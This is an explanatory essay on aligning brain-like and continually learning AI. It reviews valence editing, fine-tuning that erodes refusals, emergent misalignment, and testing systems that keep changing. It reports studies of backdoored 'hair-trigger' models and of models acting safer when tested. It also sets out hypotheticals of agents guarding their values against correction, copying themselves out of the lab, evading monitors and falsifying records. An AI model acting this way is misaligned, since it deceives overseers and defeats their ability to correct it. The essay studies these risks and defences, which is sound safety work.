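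These useful steps could then compete with the goal. Suppose flourishing has a fixed value of 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. If keeping a to-do list always led directly to flourishing, temporal-difference learning would raise its value from zero to 0.9 after one repetition, to about 5.9 after ten, and eventually to 9. In the simple model of valence, a thought entirely about to-do lists would then score 9, while a thought that was 80% flourishing and 20% neutral would score 8.

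Byrnes says nothing in the code would mark flourishing as the goal and the list as only a means. The agent might reflect on what it cares about and choose the list. He expects a useful step to gain less value than the goal it serves, but the difference in this example is small, with the list at 9 and flourishing at 10. He says he is only hoping that the agent's good feelings about flourishing won't disappear entirely.

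*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a stronger safeguard, in which developers would change the learning algorithm so that the desire for flourishing could never fade and no other desire could become comparably strong. If no other valence could exceed 2, any thought that was more than one-fifth flourishing, with its remaining parts neutral, would have a higher valence than every thought without flourishing. Keeping the other desires weak might leave the agent without some useful habits, but Byrnes thinks it could still be very capable because it could plan.

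### How well researchers can find and edit concepts

The plan relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in response to almost any question. Finding a concept and acting on it to change the model's behaviour is much of what the plan requires. But the researchers had made the concept more active, which is different from making the model value it, just as a person can think about spiders constantly without liking them.

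Practical uses have been less successful. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that detailed maps between neurons and concepts generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies. Developers would need something like a lie detector to tell whether an AI's helpfulness is sincere. The overview also says that researchers gave up on finding a single technique for everything, though the field has recently started to feel exciting again.

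One commenter on plans of this kind estimated that steering a model through its internal concepts is usually about 70% accurate in unfamiliar situations. If that rough figure were right and the failures were independent, ten unfamiliar situations in a row would all go well about 3% of the time. An edit can also appear to work when it hasn't, as seems to have happened with most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested.

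A brain-like AGI would be easier to edit than a language model in one respect. Its value function would be a separate part of the design, so developers would know where to make the change. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested a similar edit in 2022 for networks that develop a general process for searching for plans. His version is harder because developers would have to find that process as well as the concept.

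Finding the concept could be harder in a brain-like AGI, which would invent many concepts that people don't have. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* warns that people may never understand some entries in its world model, and compares them to the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if people could understand any one entry after careful study, there would be millions to study. The number matters less for this plan because developers need to find only one concept and can set the others to zero without understanding them. But to check that one, they would need to understand at least some of the entries it connects to.

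A more serious difference is that a planner would search for whatever activated the chosen concept most strongly. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is bad but still strongly activates the neurons for flourishing. A chatbot might never come across such a plan, but an agent that compared a million plans would find about 100 of them, and would choose one that scored higher than all the good plans. Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing controllers similarly exploited errors in their world models. So a concept that works well for steering a language model could still fail as a planner's goal.

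### Herd's case for the plan, and Byrnes's growing doubts

Herd considers this one of the two most promising alignment plans he has found. The other is his own proposal for language-model agents, in which developers state the goal in ordinary words. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), he argues that both plans, like Wentworth's, avoid the hardest part of reinforcement learning because developers choose a goal from concepts the system already has instead of building one through reward.

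Herd compares this to teaching an alien what kindness means. You could show it many examples of people helping others, but it might conclude that you meant something more like charity, and disapprove of that. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and then signal that this was the concept you meant. Herd also expects prediction to produce better concepts than reward, because prediction gives the agent much more detailed feedback.

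The plan also suits the kinds of AI that Herd thinks developers are likely to build anyway, and it would add little design work or computing. If it worked, most developers might adopt it voluntarily. Even so, Herd puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50%, and he says it is unclear whether the alignment would last in a system that kept learning. He also worries that a promising but untested plan could give companies an excuse to go ahead at full speed.

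A commenter questioned Herd's contrast with reinforcement learning, arguing that if feedback training mainly selects from what a language model has already learned, then it also selects goals from learned knowledge. This is a fair point about language models, but the contrast holds for a brain-like AGI, because reward would have to create its wants in the first place.

Herd would choose a goal like "do what I mean, and check with me" over Byrnes's example of human flourishing, because it is simpler and lets people correct mistakes. He thinks current language models adequately understand an instruction to make sure a team can shut them down. A brain-like AGI would probably understand it too, but to make the AGI want this, developers would have to find a first-person concept, the hardest kind to locate. Herd's goal therefore suits his own plan for language-model agents better than it suits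 Byrnes's plan.

By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic. One reason, explained in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is that "human flourishing" largely means "good". People judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing by consulting their own feelings about it, so the concept seems to work in every situation. An agent without human social instincts would have only its learned associations, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant. Language models can answer questions about strange futures sensibly, but he attributes this to all the science fiction on the internet and people's reactions to it.

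A commenter on the essay replied that people learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. Concern for distant strangers spread partly through argument, and an agent could learn those arguments from books. It might then judge new situations much better than Byrnes expects, but it would have to care about those judgments. The edit would give a high valence to its concept of flourishing, which might not include the moral reasoning it had read about.

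## Do values set at one time survive later learning?

Even if developers manage to give an agent good values, by editing its valences or through reward, those values may change as the agent keeps learning, perhaps for years. No brain-like AGI exists, so the experimental evidence comes from language models that researchers trained further after alignment.

### Harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that customers could damage a model's safety training by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through either Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection about images. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1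 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The models also became consistently more likely to help with malware and fraud than with some other kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might make them less likely to refuse.

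Those models are old, but the newer ones that Bach and colleagues trained on harmless tasks had the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also found it after training aligned models on only 100 harmless examples. The models complied with almost no harmful requests before this training and with as many as 85.7% afterwards, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

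Researchers disagree about why harmless training weakens safety training. In 2025, Guan and colleagues blamed a small number of unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen at random, or for low conflict, did about as much damage. They then decoded the model's internal activity to see which words each layer pointed to. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up stronger.

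Refusals were also easy to restore with a few safety examples. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut compliance by 50% without any training. The model apparently still represents a request as harmful, but this no longer determines what it writes. If so, repeated alignment training might need very little data to repair this kind of damage. But refusal is a narrow measure, because a model may stop refusing without having acquired worse aims.

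### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

A result called emergent misalignment comes closer to a change in values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

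In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data also raised its rate of misaligned answers, from zero to 40.7%, and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations in a direction that had represented honesty before the training. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above its original level. The model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% or 20.8% of the time, so restoring honesty did not fully restore its other values.

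The bad character appears to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of activity that was common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training and was already in the model before any of them. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits Byrnes's view that fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours the model already has.

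It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training could quickly reverse the misalignment, but this recovery mostly vanished when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across 13 datasets and warned that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways.

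In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance. Early stopping is useful for a company with a fixed dataset, but a system that learns from its work for years has no obvious point at which to stop.

A brain-like AGI would have no characters learned in pretraining, so this mechanism would not apply. Something similar might still happen through its concepts. In Byrnes's account, valence attaches to whatever the agent is thinking about, so if it were rewarded while thinking of a sale as fooling a customer, it might come to like fooling people in general. This is a guess, and the language-model results are not evidence for or against it.

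### Whether aligned models drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a general explanation for the fragility of alignment. They claim that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, because it learned that behaviour from far more data. They call this elasticity, and compare the model to two springs joined end to end. When you pull on the pair, the same force acts on both, and the weaker one stretches further. In their formula, the size of a dataset plays the part of a spring's stiffness:

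F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further a disturbance moves the model's behaviour from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment 10 million, a small disturbance would move the model's behaviour a million times further from its alignment data than from its pretraining data.

The figure of a million should not be taken literally. The derivation treats the model as learning all its datasets together, but developers train on one after another, and the order surely matters. The derivation also relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main weakness.

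To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained state. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

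This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The second round of training taught unsafe answers directly, so the models would have become less safe with or without elasticity. Any score also falls more slowly as it nears its minimum. In another test, Ji and colleagues saved snapshots during fine-tuning and found that a later snapshot could learn to imitate an earlier one more easily than the reverse. The difference was consistent but sometimes tiny, with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 in one case.

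Bach and colleagues looked for the same drift using harmless data, by measuring how far each trained model's behaviour was from that of its pretrained and aligned versions. Training Qwen2.5 on the examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most, and left the model at a distance of 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one. Training on examples with moderate gradients gave distances of 0.18 and 0.17. The more harmful training therefore left the model closer to its pretrained state.

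Llama 3.1 moved in the same direction, but even after the more harmful training it was much closer to the aligned version (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51). The largest gradients also tended to point back towards the pretrained weights, though only in the final layers and with modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. Guo and colleagues also traced the loss of refusals to the final layers. The two explanations may therefore be compatible, because a small return towards pretraining in those layers might be enough to disconnect the refusals while leaving most of what the model learned in alignment unchanged.

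### What would pull on an agent with no pretrained state

A brain-like AGI would have no pretrained behaviour to return to. The nearest equivalent is its reward function, which would keep producing new training signals for as long as the agent ran. After alignment training, the value function would gradually move towards whatever the reward function favoured in the agent's current surroundings. A language model that drifts back towards its pretraining at least moves closer to ordinary human writing, much of which is decent, whereas a reward function could pull an agent towards almost anything.

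In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, Byrnes thinks people keep learning and gradually settle into whatever suits their innate rewards. He prefers this account of personality to one in which children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and stay stuck with them for life. He cites studies in which the effects of parenting fade once children grow up. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he adds that identical twins who grow up in different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as those who grow up together.

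He also explains why parents have so little control. A parent might praise a child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding can get that reward 3,000 times a day, at exactly the moment of the thought. Alignment training would have similarly little control over an agent whose own reward function favoured something else.

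The comparison has limits. The studies cover a fairly normal range of families, and Byrnes agrees that a twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. Some early learning, such as regional accents and certain phobias, also lasts. One commenter pointed out that a person may never have most of the experiences that could change them, even if nothing in principle prevents it.

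Another commenter went further and suggested raising an AGI through a kind of curriculum, as people raise children. Byrnes agreed that developers must design the training environment together with the reward function. But he thinks some reward functions are so bad that no environment could make up for them, and that the agent will eventually learn in the real world, which developers can't design.

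### A reward that keeps correcting mistakes

One large advantage of continuing reward is that an agent can discover that it has learned the wrong goal. During training, an agent may learn a goal that fits its past rewards but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. A language model with frozen weights keeps such a goal until somebody retrains it.

Suppose an agent values a new activity at 8, but the activity brings an immediate reward of only 2 and leads to nothing else. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error of 6 falls below 1 after 18 attempts. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that misgeneralised goals therefore matter in only two situations:

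- **Irreversible acts.** If the agent copies itself out of the laboratory, builds another AGI or permanently edits its own reward function, a correction afterwards comes too late.
- **Deliberate incomplete exploration.** The agent may avoid an experience because it doesn't want the experience to change it. Byrnes has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted.

These exceptions are broad, because the acts people fear most from an AGI are irreversible. An agent in charge of a hospital could also do serious harm in 18 attempts. Still, Byrnes is right that most of the agent's everyday behaviour will come to depend less on how its early training generalised and more on its reward function.

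That helps only if the reward function is right. Suppose alignment training has taught an agent to value honest reports at 5 and flattering ones at 1, but its customers then reward honest reports at 2 and flattering ones at 4. At the same learning rate, the process that corrected the first agent's mistake will make this agent value flattery more than honesty after it has tried each 11 times.

If the agent never tried flattery, it would stay honest, because honesty's value would fall only to 2 and flattery's would stay at 1. Avoiding an experience can therefore protect an agent's values, good or bad, from a reward that would change them.

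### Too much correction or too little

Byrnes discusses this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He calls reward-driven updates to an agent's desires "sculpting" because they gradually shape those desires to fit the reward function.

Too much sculpting also makes an agent's desires fit the reward function's mistakes. For example, an agent rewarded for getting good feedback may force people to give good feedback. Developers could stop the sculpting so that the agent's desires stay the same while it keeps learning about the world.

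The simplest way to preserve desires would be to set their learning rate to zero after a certain time, but Byrnes thinks this is too crude. Early stopping worked in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* because the models learned what the developers wanted first and the misconduct later. Byrnes expects an agent to learn them in the opposite order. When it misleads someone and gets caught, the person is immediately annoyed, so "don't get caught" is easier to learn than "don't mislead people". Stopping early would then preserve the desire to avoid getting caught, not the desire to avoid misleading people.

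Developers could be more selective by protecting one chosen desire, as in the valence-editing plan, or by allowing updates only in certain situations, as Byrnes thinks the brain does with compassion. But this could protect mistaken reactions as well as sensible ones. If just thinking of a spider causes fear, the fear can keep reinforcing itself, and thousands of harmless encounters may not remove it. An agent with a protected but mistaken idea of harm could be equally hard to correct.

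The agent might also stop the updates by avoiding certain experiences or changing its own learning rates. Byrnes imagines a man working on a long project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed and the drug would take away his motivation to finish it. An AGI with long-term goals would have the same reason to keep its desires as they are.

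Byrnes considers this a very strong tendency but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want and think of them as growing wiser. A commenter doubted that this example would apply to a mind much more capable than a human one, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

Stopping the updates also makes the agent's desires harder to predict. While reward continues, people can read the reward function and try to predict what the agent will end up wanting. Once updates stop, its desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on its random initialization. Byrnes calls this a minor problem because people could still make some guesses.

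Companies also have a practical reason to leave the updates on. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that reinforcement learners should never stop learning after deployment, because the world around them keeps changing. Their argument is about performance, not values, but a company that accepted it would be reluctant to freeze its agents' desires.

One commenter objected that the words "over" and "under" suggest a safe amount in the middle. An agent could have both problems at once, for example by exploiting its customers' ratings while keeping an outdated idea of what harms them. This seems right, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have found a middle that works. He only hopes the distinction makes the problem clearer.

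### Concepts that split as knowledge grows

Even if developers could hold a desire fixed, the concept it refers to might change. Byrnes regards this as the major danger of too little sculpting. Concepts like helpfulness are loose bundles of associations, and an agent will keep rearranging those associations as it learns.

He gives the example of an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom the agent could persuade to give up her faith. This might make her happier, but it would go against values she holds now. Until then, the agent may never have had to distinguish between making people better off and respecting what they want. It now has two concepts where it used to have one, and the original desire doesn't determine how much of its valence each should get. New technology could produce far stranger cases.

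A person would consult her own feelings about the case, but Byrnes doesn't know what an AGI without human social instincts would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused old concept with new ones. These would start with a neutral valence, so the AGI would no longer care about the matter.

An agent could settle such cases the way people do if its reward function contained something like human social instincts. But then reward would have to keep shaping its desires, and any flaws in the reward function would matter again. Some researchers hope instead to find concepts precise enough never to split. Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the agent could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from rogue AGIs.

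Byrnes admits he has no crisp argument for expecting such an agent's mistakes to be blatant. Others expect a gradual decline, or a good future that falls short of what was possible. One commenter thought Byrnes undersold current models, and guessed that Claude Opus 4's moral judgements were closer than most people's to those Byrnes would reach after a day's reflection. Even if that is true, Claude Opus 4 was trained on human writing about morality, so its judgements offer limited reassurance about an agent that learned from scratch.

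Learning new facts could also change what an agent values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that being the same person over time consists only in psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future and not at all about other people's. Similarly, an AI that valued conscious welfare might decide that consciousness, as people usually think of it, doesn't exist. It could then keep caring about welfare anyway, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters.

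This argument is based on what philosophers have done, so it doesn't establish how often an AI would do the same. The closest experimental evidence is that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved a model's conduct. But Anthropic's researchers wrote those documents for that purpose, and training on them is very different from an agent discovering a troubling fact on its own.

### Reflection that replaces many values with one

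Values can also change when an agent tries to make them consistent. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, uses "value systematisation" to mean that an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. In his main example, utilitarianism, someone starts with ordinary beliefs about kindness, fairness and keeping promises, then decides that they all matter because they increase welfare. Utilitarianism gives clear answers where the old beliefs were vague, much as relativity did in physics.

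The result might be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as killing everyone to end all suffering. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons to expect capable agents to reflect on their goals. An agent that is meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will find that these aims sometimes conflict, and may rank one above the others. It will also face situations where people have no settled preferences for it to follow. Developers may also ask for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach values it genuinely endorses after careful thought.

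A continual learner would keep the conclusions it reached this way, but some of its values may survive the process better than others. An agent that wants a certain outcome in ten years has a reason to make sure it still wants it next year, while a preference about the present moment gives it no such reason. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gave the example of someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. He dislikes the smell but would happily wear a mask that kept him from noticing it. An agent that merely found lying unpleasant might likewise look for a way to lie without the unpleasantness.

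In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that an AGI's desires about consequences might, in the long run, override its desires to act in a certain way, such as honestly or helpfully. He has spent a long time thinking about this failure, and he thinks an AGI would need both kinds of desire. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he thought the argument for this outcome was probably wrong or at least overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all his intelligence to be one and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around.

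The two views conflict less than they seem to. A good friend usually wants to remain a good friend, so he would refuse a pill that made him stop caring. Similarly, an honest agent that also wanted to stay honest would have a reason to protect its honesty, so its honesty would probably be sturdier. But this desire would not protect the agent if its concept of honesty split, because it could still reinterpret what honesty means.

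### How continual learning could make values sturdier

An agent with good values could use its intelligence to keep them. It could avoid work that rewards dishonesty, as people avoid addictive drugs, or ask its developers to change the reward. Some alignment researchers have hoped that an AI would learn to manage changes in its values this way before the changes went too far. A language model with frozen weights can't protect its values when a customer fine-tunes it, though it doesn't need to protect them from later learning until then.

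Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, they could train it on that situation right away, which might be more reliable than adding another instruction to its system prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cautions that methods that work well for teaching skills may not work as well for alignment.

Reflection could also help values survive later learning. Anthropic appears to believe that values generalise better once a model has examined and endorsed them. An agent that understood why honesty matters might stay honest in situations its training never covered, and have less trouble when two of its values conflicted. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give this some support, since training on answers that explained the ethical reasoning worked much better than training on similar answers without it. However, those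 models did not choose or revise their own values, and the researchers tested them only after training had ended.

All of this requires the agent's values to be good by the time it can protect them. An agent that disliked being corrected could avoid experiences that would change its mind, and reflection might only give it better reasons to resist. Developers would therefore want to keep the agent open to correction while they had doubts about its values, even though that would also leave its good values less protected.

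## Can testing keep up with a system that keeps changing?

If an agent's values can change after release, its developers will want to know when that happens. Developers now run most safety tests before release, and the results describe the model as it was then. If a system kept learning, they would have to retest it as the results went out of date, or monitor it some other way.

### What a test of a fixed model shows

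The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the current routine as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Because the model is frozen, people use the same one that evaluators tested. Suppose testers draw 3,000 requests at random from the kind that users send, and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. The test is weak evidence about unusual requests, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. But the result stays equally reliable over time as long as the weights and the kinds of request don't change.

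An update gives the model a new failure rate, which the old sample didn't measure. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals, often for good reasons, and it learns that agreeing tends to please people. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and answer them more cautiously. After six months the original test report could be badly wrong, although nobody has attacked the system.

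How quickly this happens depends on what the system can change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning:

- In-context learning lasts for one session.
- Storage-based learning carries over between sessions through notes or other files, while the weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, usually its weights.

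The first two are already common. A brain-like AGI would learn in the third way, and each of a thousand copies in different jobs would soon need its own report. Which parts of a report an update will affect is also hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality.

### Models built to fail after one harmless update

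Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, asked whether passing a test could ever guarantee good behaviour after an update. They start with a set of forbidden pairs (x, y), such as a request for bomb instructions and a reply that supplies them. A model passes if it never answers any x with its forbidden y. The developers then update the weights θ once, on a dataset V:

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

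Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. The model counts as robust to V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this update, whatever the step size. Bakman and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that passing the test never implies robustness, even if V is entirely harmless. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can establish robustness either, even with unlimited questions.

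Two networks can give the same outputs in every test and still behave differently after the same training step. For example, suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. One version has weights of 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both return their input unchanged, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. Each version then trains for one step on the same example, in which an input of 1 should give 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for each weight depends on the size of the other, so the two versions change by different amounts. The first ends up with weights of 1.1 and 1.1 and multiplies its input by 1.21. The second ends up with 10.01 and 1.1 and multiplies its input by about 11.

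The proof does this by choosing matrices that make the update produce a particular forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the network's spare parameters.

To get the same effect in real language models, they trained them to minimise

L(θ; good) + L(θ − η ∇L(θ; harmless); bad)

The first term rewards good answers now, and the second rewards bad answers after one training step of size η on harmless data, in this case 32 ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on tests of harmful requests, trivia questions, and invented "private" facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

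| Version and update | Safe replies | Correct trivia answers | Private facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before any update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after the 32 Alpaca requests | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before any update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after the same 32 requests | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after other Alpaca requests | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Fragile, after requests from Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
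| Fragile, after school mathematics problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The researchers built these models to fail, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces anything similar. The ordinary Llama barely changed after one update, although longer training on harmless data does weaken refusals in ordinary models. With an update step ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't build a model that passed testing before the update and failed after it. Their definition of robustness is also very strict, since a large enough step can wreck any network.

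Given this result, a developer can't argue that a system will stay safe as it learns just because it has passed every behavioural test so far. The theorem assumes learning by gradient descent, which a brain-like AGI might not use, but its designers would still need some reason to think that its good behaviour will continue as it learns.

Testers could update a copy of the system and see how it behaves. This would have exposed the fragile Llama, but only if they had updated the copy on suitable data. A tester who used only the mathematics problems would have passed the model.

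### Why months of memory are hard to simulate

A trial update tests one step of learning, but an agent at work might keep learning for months. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, who thinks developers may be able to create a fake memory bank as large as a real one, but will find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect found in real memories.

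Suppose an agent has spent six months buying parts for a factory. In March a supplier caused a shortage, and the agent hid it by changing the date on an order. A manager praised the result, so the agent handled the next shortage the same way, and a colleague came to rely on the false dates. To test how such an agent would respond to an auditor, developers would have to invent emails, orders and habits for the colleague that were all consistent with each other. They would also have to invent past decisions that the agent really would have made.

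If an agent keeps its memories as text, testers can at least write some and load them. A brain-like AGI would store what it had learned in its networks, so testers would have to run it through a whole simulated history. The post is cautiously optimistic that ordinary audits will be good enough for agents that store limited memories as text, but it doesn't extend that optimism to agents that can change without limit.

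### Testing at intervals

Developers could avoid inventing memories by testing a copy of the working agent that includes its real memories. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the problem that an agent that learns from its tests may learn how to pass them. Deleting the copy after the test would deal with this, since the original would have no memory of the test.

The main difficulty is the number of tests. Testing a thousand copies once a week would take 52,000 rounds a year, and each result would start going out of date immediately. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every step of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose forecasting instead. Before release, evaluators would run the system through many long simulated histories, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and conduct. They would use the records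 to train a monitor that predicts how a system in a given state will change after particular experiences. After release, the monitor could warn that a particular copy was likely to change for the worse.

This might fail for two reasons. Learning could be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour. Or the system could have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach a bad one. Simulating more good histories can't rule out a danger, although one bad history would prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues also expect curiosity to make a system harder to predict, but to take it into situations that testers would otherwise miss. A brain-like AGI would probably need curiosity. The only working forecast they cite is for in-context learning, so the proposal is untested for the continual learning that matters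 most here.

They suggest designing systems that are easier to test, for example by limiting how much a copy can learn before a check, or by rolling back its learning when forecasts become unreliable. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured how such checks might affect safety and performance, using agents that act through a body. Checking each upgrade before activating it cut the rate of unsafe activations from about 60% to zero. Task success fell by about 5.5 percentage points, though this could have been chance (p = 0.094). That is a good trade-off, but the developers could hold each upgrade back until the checks were complete. With an agent that learns during every task, developers would have to impose such a pause.

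Companies might keep the learning system to themselves and release snapshots of it only as fast as they can test them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this plausible. This approach would protect customers from untested versions, but the version inside the company would always be the most capable and the least tested.

### Letting an earlier snapshot veto its successor

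Byrnes compares the developers' problem to that of a new president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption but can't dictate what she will want in six months. She can give an honest accountant her bank passwords and keep meeting a sensible friend, but nothing guarantees that she will stay honest. Unlike her, an AGI's developers can save a copy of the system while it seems trustworthy, then occasionally start it up and let it veto some of the later version's decisions.

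Byrnes thinks giving an earlier snapshot of the system a veto over the later version may be a good idea, but he sees two problems. The later version might trick the snapshot, since it knows more and can predict how the snapshot would react. The later version might also have changed for the better, in which case the veto would preserve an old mistake. For example, a snapshot that equated helping people with obeying them might block a refusal that the later version was right to make.

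The age of the snapshot matters, as it does for the reference model in repeated alignment training. A year-old copy may not be able to evaluate the current system's plans, while last week's copy would share almost all of its successor's faults. Requiring both copies to agree would be safer, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of learning because the old copy would veto any plan it couldn't evaluate. A veto therefore seems most useful for a short list of actions that should always look wrong, such as disabling a log or moving the system's weights to another computer.

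### Repeated interpretability checks

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares behavioural testing to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. It suggests inspecting the internal features that keep the model's behaviour safe. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. This check might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

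Researchers would have to measure how strongly a model's internal signal for refusing affects its output relative to other signals, as well as whether it still exists. When Guo and colleagues trained models on harmless examples, the refusal signal survived, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. A monitor that checked only whether the refusal signal was present would have passed models that no longer refused.

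With a brain-like AGI, developers could record the valence of "honesty" every night and investigate if it fell. But the valence could stay the same while the concept changed, so they would have to keep confirming that the neurons they were measuring still represented honesty. The Initiative acknowledges that today's methods describe a fixed network and that nobody has mature tools for following a feature through millions of updates. These checks are still worth developing because they could reveal faults that questioning the system would not.

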